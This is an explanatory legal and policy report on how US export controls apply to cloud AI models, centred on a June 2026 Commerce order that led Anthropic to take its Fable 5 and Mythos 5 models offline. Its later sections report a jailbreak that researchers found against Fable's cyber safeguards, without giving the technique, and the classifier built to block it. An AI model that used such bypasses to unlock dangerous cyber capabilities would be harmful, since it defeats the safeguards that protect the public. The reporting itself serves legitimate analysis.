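# Export Controls on Cloud AI: Regulating Single Queries or Directing the Provider

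## What US export law controls, and what happens when someone queries a cloud model

Export controls are laws that restrict sending goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries. In the United States, the main rules for items with both civilian and military uses are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The State Department licenses weapons exports, and the Treasury Department runs economic sanctions (Cremean, *AI Export Controls*, 2025).

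These rules have affected AI mostly through hardware. Cremean found that the government was slow to add AI software to its control list after 2018 and concentrated on data center chips. But a person who uses an AI model in the cloud receives neither a chip nor a copy of the model. The user sends a text prompt over the internet to a data center, where the provider's computers run the trained model on it, a step called inference, and send back an answer. US law is unclear on whether any part of this exchange counts as an export. The question became urgent in June 2026, when Commerce ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to cut off foreign nationals from two of them.

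### Items, lists and licenses

The EAR apply to items, which BIS defines as "commodities, software, and technology." The definition does not include services, so in advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014 BIS treated renting out computing power as a service outside the EAR. A separate provision does restrict some activities by Americans, such as supporting chemical weapons programs or certain foreign military-intelligence work.

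BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the EAR, defines three regulated acts. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner. A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in end use or end user within a single foreign country. A company in Virginia that emails a controlled blueprint to Toronto has exported it. The blueprint remains under US jurisdiction after it leaves the country, so if the Toronto firm forwards it to Mexico City, that is a reexport, and if the firm passes it to another company across town, that is an in-country transfer.

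An item can be subject to the EAR and still need no license. To find out whether one is needed, exporters usually check the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit of an ECCN gives the category, and the letter after it gives the product group. UMBC's *Export Control Definitions and Commonly Used Phrases* lists the product groups, from A for equipment to D for software and E for technology. ECCN 3A090, for instance, covers advanced AI chips, with the 3 standing for electronics and the A for equipment. The ECCN and the destination together determine whether the exporter needs a license. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labeled EAR99, and most of them ship without a license.

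In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added certain model weights to this list as ECCN 4E091. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally removed the entry on November 19, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). No ECCN now names model weights.

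The EAR also contain end-use and end-user controls, which depend on what the recipient will do with an item or who the recipient is. These controls can apply to EAR99 items as well as listed ones. Many of them depend on what the exporter knows. BIS defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that a fact is true or an event will occur, and it infers that awareness from willful avoidance of facts, so an exporter is not protected by deliberately failing to ask.

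Where a license requirement applies, the exporter must apply to BIS for a license or fit the transaction within a license exception, which is a standing permission with conditions attached. Under ECRA, a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Without proving willfulness, BIS can impose civil fines of $300,000 (a figure that rises with inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It can also take away a company's right to export. Each unlicensed transaction can be a separate violation, so the risk is harder to manage for a firm that answers millions of prompts a day than for one that ships a few hundred machines a year.

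### Technology, release and the deemed export

Under section 734.13 of the EAR, "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States also counts as an export. This is called a deemed export, and BIS treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Universities and technology companies encounter this rule mainly when they hire from abroad. The EAR defines almost every term in the rule, and BIS (2016) revised most of those definitions together, partly to align them with the State Department's rules on weapons.

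A *foreign person* is any individual who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. The term also covers foreign governments, international organizations, and companies that are neither incorporated nor organized to do business in the United States. A Canadian company's subsidiary incorporated in Delaware is therefore not a foreign person, but a Canadian who works there on a work visa is.

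*Technology.* *Technology Definitions*, from the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration, reprints the EAR definition: information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. The information can take any form, including a blueprint or a conversation. Many entries on the control list, however, cover only technology that is "required" for a listed item. BIS explains the word with a hypothetical product that it controls at 400 MHz and above. Production methods A, B and C get a manufacturer to 399 MHz, and adding methods D and E gets it to 400 MHz or more. Only D and E are required technology. The other three may be just as indispensable to making the product, but they are not "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled performance.

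*Source code and object code.* Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into object code, which a machine executes. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code. Showing a controlled program's source code to a foreign engineer in an American office is therefore a deemed export, but letting her run the compiled program is not. Sending either kind of code abroad is an ordinary export.

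Section 734.15 lists two routes to release. One is visual or other inspection by a foreign person that reveals technology or source code. The other is an oral or written exchange of technology or source code. Inspection counts only if it reveals technology or source code, so a visitor who walks past a sealed machine and learns nothing about how to build it has not triggered a release.

Unclassified technology and software count as "published," and fall outside the EAR, once they are available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. Examples in section 734.7 include open libraries, public websites, conferences open to the interested public, and subscriptions anyone can buy. The exclusion does not apply to certain encryption software or to files that let a machine tool produce a firearm. Otherwise, the EAR does not restrict the export of a formula in a public textbook,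 however sensitive its subject.

### Private letters and public rules

Most license requirements come from published regulations. BIS can also create one by notifying a single company, in an is-informed letter, that it now needs a license for the transactions the letter describes. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* locates this tool in Part 744 of the EAR, which contains the end-use and end-user controls.

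BIS can give a company notice with few formalities. Under a parallel provision for foreign-made items, only two senior officials and people acting at their direction can give such notices. An official may give notice orally if a written version follows within two working days. The company can then apply for a license, but it has to stop the transactions in the meantime. Companies that have received no notice can't assume their transactions are allowed, because the rest of the regulations still apply to them.

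Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government keeps the letters private and that they often precede a broader public restriction.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein stressed in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that a letter imposes a license requirement immediately, without the usual process of publishing a proposal and collecting comments first. Published export rules can be nearly as fast. BIS put its November 2026 rule on data centers on public display on November 16 and brought it into force on November 19, and the 60-day comment period began only then. Letters and published rules differ more clearly in whom they bind and who can read them. A published rule applies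 to every company in the same position, while a letter binds only its addressee, so a competitor with a similar product can carry on selling. Lawyers can openly debate a published rule's definitions and exceptions, but outsiders cannot examine the government's reasoning in a letter unless someone releases it.

### A prompt from Boston

Suppose a Canadian engineer working in Boston on a temporary visa queries an AI model that runs in a data center in Virginia. Her prompt goes to Virginia as text, and the answer comes back as text. The weights, the provider's code and the chips all stay in Virginia. Harvard Law Review notes that users of this kind of service never see the model's weights, architecture or source code.

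Nothing has crossed a border, so the only possible export is a deemed export, which requires that she received technology or source code. A lawyer could argue that using the model amounts to a release of the model, though this is hard to reconcile with a definition of release based on revealing things. The lawyer could instead point to the answer, which she clearly received.

Most answers would not be subject to the EAR. A summary of a novel is not subject to them because it falls outside their definition of technology. An explanation that repeats a public textbook is technology, but it is excluded because it is already published. The hard case is an answer containing unpublished know-how for a listed item, such as a method for casting jet engine turbine blades. Even then, how the rules apply depends on who is reading the answer and where.

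| Who reads the answer, and where | Possible act, if the answer holds controlled technology | Country that decides the license requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian on a work visa, Boston | Deemed export | Canada |
| The same engineer with a green card, Boston | None, since she is no longer a foreign person | None |
| Engineer born in China, now a Canadian citizen, on a work visa in Boston | Deemed export | Canada |
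| Chinese citizen on a work visa, Boston | Deemed export | China |
| US citizen on a business trip, Toronto | Ordinary export | Canada |

BIS requires a license to export know-how about turbine blades to China but not to Canada. If a Canadian and a Chinese citizen in the same office typed the same prompt and received the same answer, the provider would need to apply for a license only for the Chinese citizen.

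### What a rule could attach to

The example contains several different things that the government might try to control, and they lead to very different rules.

Rozenshtein considers model weights the clearest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. A control on weights would affect the AI company's foreign employees who work with them directly, but not the engineer in Boston, who never receives them. Rozenshtein warns that those employees may include the researchers best placed to fix whatever problem worried the government.

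A rule about answers would be a query-level control, which applies to each request and answer according to its content and recipient. Before showing an answer, the provider would have to decide whether it contains controlled technology and whether the user may receive it. These services handle too many requests for people to make those decisions, so the provider would use a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it flags.

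The government could instead use an account-level control, which applies to each customer according to identity, nationality, ownership or pattern of use. The provider can then check customers at sign-up and periodically afterwards, rather than at every prompt. Identifying the customer is difficult, however. Our engineer may well be using her employer's account through an API, the interface by which a customer's software sends requests to the model. In that case, the provider deals with a Delaware corporation and has no reason to know that the user is Canadian.

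Controlling access itself calls for a provider-level directive, an order to the company that runs the model. The order covers the model or service as a whole, and might require the company to delay a release or switch a model off. Nobody has to read the engineer's prompt or check her nationality, because the order only determines whether the service is available. The EAR have little that directly fits such an order. In the closest provisions, BIS classifies a software license key the same way as the program it unlocks, and restricts sharing passwords and similar access information when the sender knows that an unauthorized release will follow. Neither provision mentions a model that stays on its provider's servers.

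Finally, a compute-level control depends on how much computing power a customer can use, whatever the customer uses it for. The November 2026 rule comes close to this. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the rule restricts exports of advanced chips to overseas data centers that supply significant volumes of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. But the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. A single prompt from Boston uses too little computing power to trigger a rule of this type.

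Real measures can mix these levels. The June 2026 letter went to one provider and covered two entire models, but its restriction was based on nationality, which a company can apply only if it knows who its users are. Much of the difficulty in this field arises because the government gives an order at one level and someone has to carry it out at another.

The law could handle the Boston engineer's exchange with the model in broadly two ways. It could treat the exchange as a possible export, whose legality depends on what the answer contains and on her citizenship, or it could leave the exchange alone and let the government direct the company that runs the model. Whether export law, and the deemed-export doctrine in particular, should reach individual queries depends on what BIS has the authority to do and on the burdens each approach would place on agencies, companies and users.

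## BIS's cloud opinions of 2009 to 2014 and the rules that followed

BIS first decided how the EAR apply to remote computing in three advisory opinions, long before anyone sold access to advanced AI models. An advisory opinion is a letter explaining how BIS reads the regulations on facts a company has described. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted that no other major export agency had issued formal guidance on cloud computing, so providers had little other guidance. The opinions came up again in 2026, in arguments against the order to Anthropic.

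### 2009: renting out computing power

In October 2008 a company asked BIS about providers that let customers store data or run programs on the provider's computers over the internet. The company said that such a provider could not see what application a customer was running. BIS (2009) replied that providing computing capacity is a service and not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not send the user any commodity, software or technology. But a provider that also sent the customer controlled software for connecting to the service would be exporting that software. Unpublished manuals or consulting on how to use the service would count as technology subject to the EAR.

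The company also asked whether the provider becomes the exporter of whatever its customers produce. Under the EAR, an exporter must be in the United States and control the shipment as a "principal party in interest," meaning a party that gets the main benefit from the deal. If an engineering firm in Toronto rents servers in Virginia, runs a simulation on them and downloads the results, the firm gets the main benefit but can't be the exporter because it is not in the United States. BIS concluded that the provider is not the exporter either, unless it acts as the firm's agent. On this reading, controlled data could leave Virginia without anyone fitting the definition of an exporter, and BIS did not explain who would then apply for a license. Nixon Peabody (2011) took this to mean that, in practice, the customer is responsible for compliance.

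BIS also told the company that a provider does not have to ask about its customers' nationality, although the EAR already restricted some remote use by nationality. A license exception called APP let companies export certain computers without an individual license, on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not access them, either physically or "computationally." BIS kept that condition for individual machines but dropped it for cloud services that spread a user's work over many machines at once, because nobody could tell which machine a given user had reached and the condition had become "impractical." BIS was therefore willing to regulate remote access when it could identify the machine. The APP condition applied to exported computers, however, so it is a weak precedent for controlling access to a server that stays in the United States.

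Some prohibitions still applied to the service. Under section 744.6 of the EAR, a US person needs a license to provide any service, even one outside the EAR, that he or she knows will directly assist work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world, or on missiles in or by listed countries. For missiles, BIS therefore told providers to consider the user's location rather than nationality. It added that Treasury sanctions might separately require a license.

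The weapons provision depends on what the provider knows, and a provider that cannot see what its customers run will seldom have the required knowledge. But an AI company that scans prompts for dangerous requests may learn exactly what a customer is working on.

### 2011: foreign staff who can see customers' files

The second opinion, which BIS lists as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports," dates from January 2011. Some of the technicians who maintain cloud companies' systems are foreign nationals working in the United States, and they may be able to read controlled technology that customers have stored on those systems. BIS decided that the provider does not need a deemed-export license for these employees. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, BIS reasoned that the provider is not the exporter of its customers' data, so it makes no deemed export when foreign administrators work on the system.

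Export Law Blog objected that a company can be a deemed exporter without being an exporter in the usual sense, simply by letting a foreign national get at controlled technology. The objection is a good one. BIS had cleared the provider in 2009 based on who benefited from the transaction, but the definition of a deemed export depends instead on whether someone released technology to a foreign person.

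The blog also said that BIS had avoided the bigger problem of the customer's liability. A US aerospace company that uploads turbine blade drawings might be liable for choosing a service whose foreign administrators can open them, even if the service is not. The blog added that the problem extends beyond the cloud, since foreign administrators may run any of the servers that carry ordinary internet traffic.

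### 2014: using software without receiving it

The first two opinions dealt with customers who brought their own data and ran programs on rented machines. In September 2014 someone asked BIS about "cloud-based storefronts," where the seller also supplies the software. Customers use all of the software's features on the seller's server and never receive a copy, whereas customers of a traditional app store download the program.

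In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS applied its 2009 reasoning and found no export of software. The foreign user sends data to a US server and gets the processed data back, while the program stays on the server. But BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context."

The EAR restrict exports of certain encryption software to government users outside a list of favored countries. In a harder case, the requester asked whether one of those government users would need a license to use the same software on a server in the United States. BIS answered that there was no basis for requiring one, because nobody was exporting the software. The government could therefore use the program remotely without a license, even though it might need one to download it.

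The trade lawyer Thomas DeButts welcomed the third opinion, writing that it "completes the picture" of how companies can sell cloud software and storage to foreign customers without an export license (DeButts 2014). National Law Review was more cautious and pointed out two ways a provider could still export something by accident. Some cloud platforms copy pieces of software into the memory of the user's computer to speed up the service, perhaps without the user noticing, and that transmission is subject to the EAR. The provider might also send the user controlled technology, a possibility BIS had acknowledged in its qualification.

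The storefront is the closest of the three situations to a modern AI service, where the model also stays on the provider's server. Under the 2014 reasoning, the provider has not exported its software, but it may have exported technology, depending on what the model's answer contains.

### 2016: access that reveals nothing

Advisory opinions rest on the facts in one company's letter, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), by contrast, applied to everyone. In it, BIS confirmed that the EAR "do not control services as such," apart from the weapons provision and a ban on servicing items involved in an export violation. But providing technology as part of a service does not exempt the transfer from the rules. For example, a consultant who emails controlled blueprints to a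 foreign client is exporting them.

This rule also introduced the requirement that an inspection reveal technology to count as a release. BIS explained that a brief look at an item is therefore not necessarily a release. Potential access is not a release either, because a person who could open a file but hasn't has learned nothing from it. Three commenters wanted the text to require explicitly that an inspection "actually" reveal technology, but BIS thought the text was already clear.

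This gives a better reason for much of the 2011 result than BIS gave at the time. A foreign administrator who has the password to a customer's folder but never opens the drawings has not received any technology. If she opens them, the 2016 rule treats her as having caused the release, because she used the password to reveal the technology. The company that stored the drawings there is generally not responsible unless it conspired with her or knew that she would break the rules. BIS had hackers in mind when it wrote this, and it did not want to punish victims for the theft.

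The rule also covered data that crosses borders without anyone reading it, as when a US manufacturer keeps its drawings in an Irish data center or a cloud system routinely moves files between countries. Under section 734.18, sending or storing controlled technology or software abroad is not an export if the data is encrypted before it crosses any national border and stays encrypted until it is inside the recipient's own systems. The encryption must meet the federal standard FIPS 140-2 or be at least as effective, and no third party may have the means to decrypt the data. The sender also may not intend to store the data in Russia or a Country Group D:5 country, although data that passes through servers there on its way across the internet does not count as stored.

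BIS had first proposed that only the final recipient could decrypt the data. Companies replied that their own networks often decrypt and re-encrypt data for technical reasons, such as connecting to a private network. BIS therefore allowed decryption inside the "security boundary" of the sender or the recipient, provided each boundary lies within a single country.

If the manufacturer keeps the decryption key in Ohio, it has not exported its drawings to Ireland. But if it sends the key to an engineer in Dublin, knowing that he will open drawings he needs a license to see, it needs the same authorization as it would to send him the drawings.

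This works well for storage but does little for AI services. A provider can encrypt an answer on its way to a user in Dublin, but if the answer contains controlled technology, the user receives that technology when she reads it.

### 2025: controlling the weights and leaving the API alone

In January 2025, BIS addressed access to advanced AI more directly with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule combined new limits on exports of advanced chips with the first export control designed for model weights.

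The new entry on the control list, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of closed (unpublished) models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. The count included later training such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and preparing data. BIS used computing power as a rough measure of what a model can do and acknowledged that better measures might come along. It set the threshold at 10^26 because the weights of smaller models were already stored around the world and similar models were available from foreign sources, so controlling them would have achieved little.

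An exporter would have needed a license to send controlled weights anywhere in the world. BIS planned to presume approval for 18 listed countries and territories, including Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, and to presume denial for most other recipients. An exception would have let companies headquartered in the United States or a listed place keep weights in most other countries without a license, if they followed strict security rules. The controls also covered weights trained abroad on chips subject to US jurisdiction.

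BIS excluded open-weight models because it judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. A company could also train an open model further without bringing it under the control, up to a limit that the preamble set at 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of a training total, whichever was higher. Closed models less capable than the best open model were exempt too, because there would be little reason to steal their weights when better ones were free to download. The control would therefore have narrowed as open models improved.

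BIS had classified weights as technology, so the deemed-export rule would have applied to foreign researchers at American AI companies. To avoid this, BIS exempted permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or one of the listed places. The exemption depended on the employer, not the employee's citizenship, so a Chinese citizen with a permanent job at an American laboratory could have worked with controlled weights without a deemed-export license under this entry. Sending the same weights to a company in Beijing would have required a license.

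BIS wrote that controlling the physical location of weights and large chip clusters would let people around the world keep using even the most advanced models through apps and APIs, "for which this rule imposes no new restrictions." In a passage for approved data-center operators, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), BIS added that it would prohibit API access only if it put equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. BIS evidently left open the possibility of restricting API access later.

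The operators had to keep records of API usage and, where weights were at risk of extraction, limit how fast information could leave through the interface. These duties were meant to stop someone from reconstructing or stealing the weights, regardless of what individual answers contained.

The rule placed more demands on cloud companies that rented out machines for training. If a customer was the US subsidiary of a company based outside the listed places and wanted to train a model large enough to fall under 4E091, BIS told the provider to ask whether the customer planned to export the resulting weights. A provider that handed over the weights without asking risked aiding a violation. BIS had told providers in 2009 that they need not ask about nationality, but it now wanted some of them to ask where a customer's parent company was based, although only for very large training runs.

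These duties never took effect in practice. Shortly before most of them were due to apply on May 15, 2025, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, as Morrison Foerster reported. Part of the rule was still in place on August 7, 2026, as shown in *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

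### The case for treating use differently from transfer

This approach appeals to providers mainly because it is predictable. A company that keeps its model in Virginia can sell access to a firm in Toronto without checking the citizenship of every employee who might use it. A Canadian engineer in Boston can use her employer's account, and no one has to decide whether she has received an export of the model.

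BIS also had security reasons for concentrating on weights. Someone who steals them can copy them instantly, use the model forever, and more easily remove the safeguards that stop it from helping with dangerous tasks. A remote user has to work through the provider's safeguards, and the provider can close the account. BIS also argued that foreign companies would find valuable uses for advanced models that American companies would not find on their own.

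But people want weights mainly for what the model can do, and much of that is available through an API. BIS justified the control on weights partly by warning that malicious users could get step-by-step instructions for making chemical or biological weapons, or build AI agents that carry out advanced cyberattacks. A hosted model could give them the same help if its safeguards failed. The government that could use restricted encryption software on an American server in 2014, even though the software never moved, is a milder example of the same problem.

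The opinions also fit AI services imperfectly. In 2009 BIS considered customers who supplied their own data and programs to a provider that could not see how they used them. An AI provider supplies the model, which may give a customer technical information that was not in the prompt. The 2009 and 2014 opinions support the view that using a model is not an export of the software behind it. They give much less protection to a provider whose model produces an answer containing controlled technology, a possibility BIS left open in 2014.

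## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In January 2025, BIS wrote that it was placing no new restrictions on people who used advanced AI models through an API. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to two of its models without a license. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Some organizations regained access to one model after two weeks, and the public regained access to the other after almost three.

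### Two versions of one model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its program for finding and fixing flaws before attackers exploit them.

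Anthropic's own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organizations had already spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

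But relations between the two sides were poor. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, and Anthropic was fighting the label in court. Officials also had doubts about who was getting Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the government approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

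Then researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday, June 11. Cai and Haslett (2026) reported in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, for Politico, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had three calls the next day with senior officials, who wanted the company to withdraw the model voluntarily. He told them the bypass was narrow and the safeguards were sound. The letter from Commerce arrived at 5:21 that afternoon.

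### What the letter required

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16. He told Amodei that, until further notice, "you must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before exporting, reexporting or transferring either model, expressly including deemed exports. The requirement covered "any destination worldwide" and any "foreign person" wherever located, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story.

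Lutnick's sentence used the ordinary vocabulary of export control and did not mention prompts, accounts or access. Anthropic nevertheless understood it as an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals. Commerce seems to have meant the same thing, because two weeks later Lutnick wrote of letting trusted partners "access" Mythos. Whether access to a hosted model counts as an export is legally disputed.

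Lutnick invoked two powers. One lets BIS require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching a foreign military-intelligence user. The other, in ECRA, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. But as Harvard Law Review points out, he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, and the restriction covered all foreign nationals, so even a Canadian engineer in Boston needed a license.

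Anthropic's own foreign staff did too. Albergotti (2026) noted in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that many of the company's employees are foreign nationals. Unlike customers, some of them work directly with the weights.

Anthropic could apply for licenses through BIS's online portal, and the requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it in another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Licensing was of little practical use for a consumer product. In a Senate Banking Committee letter (2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that export licenses took an average of 62 days to process in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. At that pace, if Anthropic had applied the day after the order, it would have received an answer in mid-August. BIS processed about 30,500 licenses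 in 2025, whereas Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people.

### Why Americans lost access too

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time. By 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived, the company had taken both models offline. Its other models kept running.

Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because an address shows roughly where a user is but not their citizenship. The Canadian engineer in Boston would have looked like any other customer in Massachusetts. Business accounts were even harder to screen, since Anthropic might know only the employer. To comply, the company needed to know the location and immigration status of everyone using the models, starting that evening. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to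 comply.

With more time, Anthropic could perhaps have kept the models running for customers willing to check their own staff. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality. Few companies could build such controls in the time available, which ran from 5:21 to 10 p.m. on a Friday.

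Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggested that shutting the models down may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic. That is possible, since a worldwide outage put far more pressure on the government than a partial one would have. But the shutdown can hardly have surprised officials, who had spent the day asking the company to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Their order concerned foreign nationals, but it led to the withdrawal they had asked for, even for American users in the United States, whom the license requirement did not cover.

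### How dangerous was the bypass?

David Sacks, a White House adviser and formerly its AI and crypto czar, gave the administration's account on X the day after the order. He wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. These safeguards separated the consumer model from Mythos's full cyber capabilities. According to Sacks, officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or take the model down, and Amodei refused. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Tom's Hardware reported that Sacks also said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the flaw.

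Other officials backed him up anonymously, telling Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of trying to get Anthropic to cooperate. They said they had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof." Semafor reported that the government also suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*, noted that it was unclear what evidence lay behind that suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

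Anthropic's account of that day is quite different. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that the government had given no earlier sign of a national security concern and then gave the company 90 minutes to act. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the flaws Fable had found were minor and already known. It conceded that no company can make a model impossible to jailbreak, but said it aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce. It also said that no tester had yet found a "universal" jailbreak that opened up a wide range of dangerous abilities.

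Anthropic then tested other models on the material in Amazon's report. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

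These tests are good evidence that the results in the report were not unusual. Outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's findings, wrote that they concerned defensive work, not mass exploitation of the model. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, had spoken with technical staff involved and said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

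But the tests don't fully address the government's concern, which was about the model behind the safeguards. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market posed less of a risk because none exceeded Mythos's level of capability. On that view, a flaw in Fable's safeguards is more serious than the same flaw in a weaker model's, even if the first person to exploit it gets nothing valuable. How much more serious depends on whether the technique could be extended to abilities that only Mythos has. Anthropic said it had seen no sign of this. If the NSA had evidence of it, Lutnick did not share it in his letter.

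### The exemption of June 26 and the withdrawal of June 30

Anthropic's technical staff met with officials almost daily after the order, and the in-person meetings began the first weekend. The first result came two weeks later, on June 26, when Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The partners were more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

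Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos to the organizations listed in an annex to the letter, their foreign employees, or its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time."

This rule was much easier to follow than the one of June 12. Anthropic only had to know which organization a customer belonged to, so a Canadian engineer at a listed company could log in without a citizenship check. An unlisted small firm in Ohio with only American employees had never needed a license, but it still couldn't get Mythos because Anthropic was restoring access only to listed organizations.

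Lutnick had left the restrictions on Fable in place, so the exemption let Anthropic's foreign staff work with the version that had fewer safeguards, while they still needed a license for the one that had more. This odd result makes some sense if Commerce cared mainly about who the users were, since Fable was meant for the general public.

On June 30, Lutnick lifted the remaining controls. He announced on X that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn," citing BIS's evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported. Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported technique, and it made Fable available worldwide again on July 1.

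| Period | Commerce's license requirement | Mythos 5 in practice | Fable 5 in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | None | Trusted Glasswing partners | General public |
| June 12 to 26 | Both models, for all foreign persons and destinations | Offline | Offline |
| June 26 to 30 | The same, except Mythos for listed organizations and Anthropic's foreign staff | Returning to more than 100 US institutions | Offline |
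| From July 1 | None | US organizations approved on June 26, with wider access under discussion | General public |

Lutnick also wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5," according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The word "approve" is striking because the president's executive order of June 2 lets developers choose whether to share new models with the government before release. After June 12, however, Anthropic could not realistically put Fable back on the market until Commerce was satisfied with it.

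### What Congress asked and what officials answered

On June 18, two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order in the US House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

They first asked Lutnick to name every provision he relied on for authority and to say whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that ECRA sets out for identifying emerging technologies. They then requested the evidence of a military-intelligence risk, the technical evaluations and the names of those who took part in them, and asked whether other models had the same capability. Two questions covered what officials had told Anthropic before the letter and whether officials had given it a chance to fix the problem. Four more covered the criteria for rescinding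 the requirement, restoring public access and granting a license, and who would decide. Finally, they asked whether other developers had received such letters or should expect them.

The members wanted a reply by June 26, which turned out to be the day of the Mythos exemption. Axios noted that the letter from that day left unclear exactly how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns, so it gave little guidance to a company trying to get a similar order lifted.

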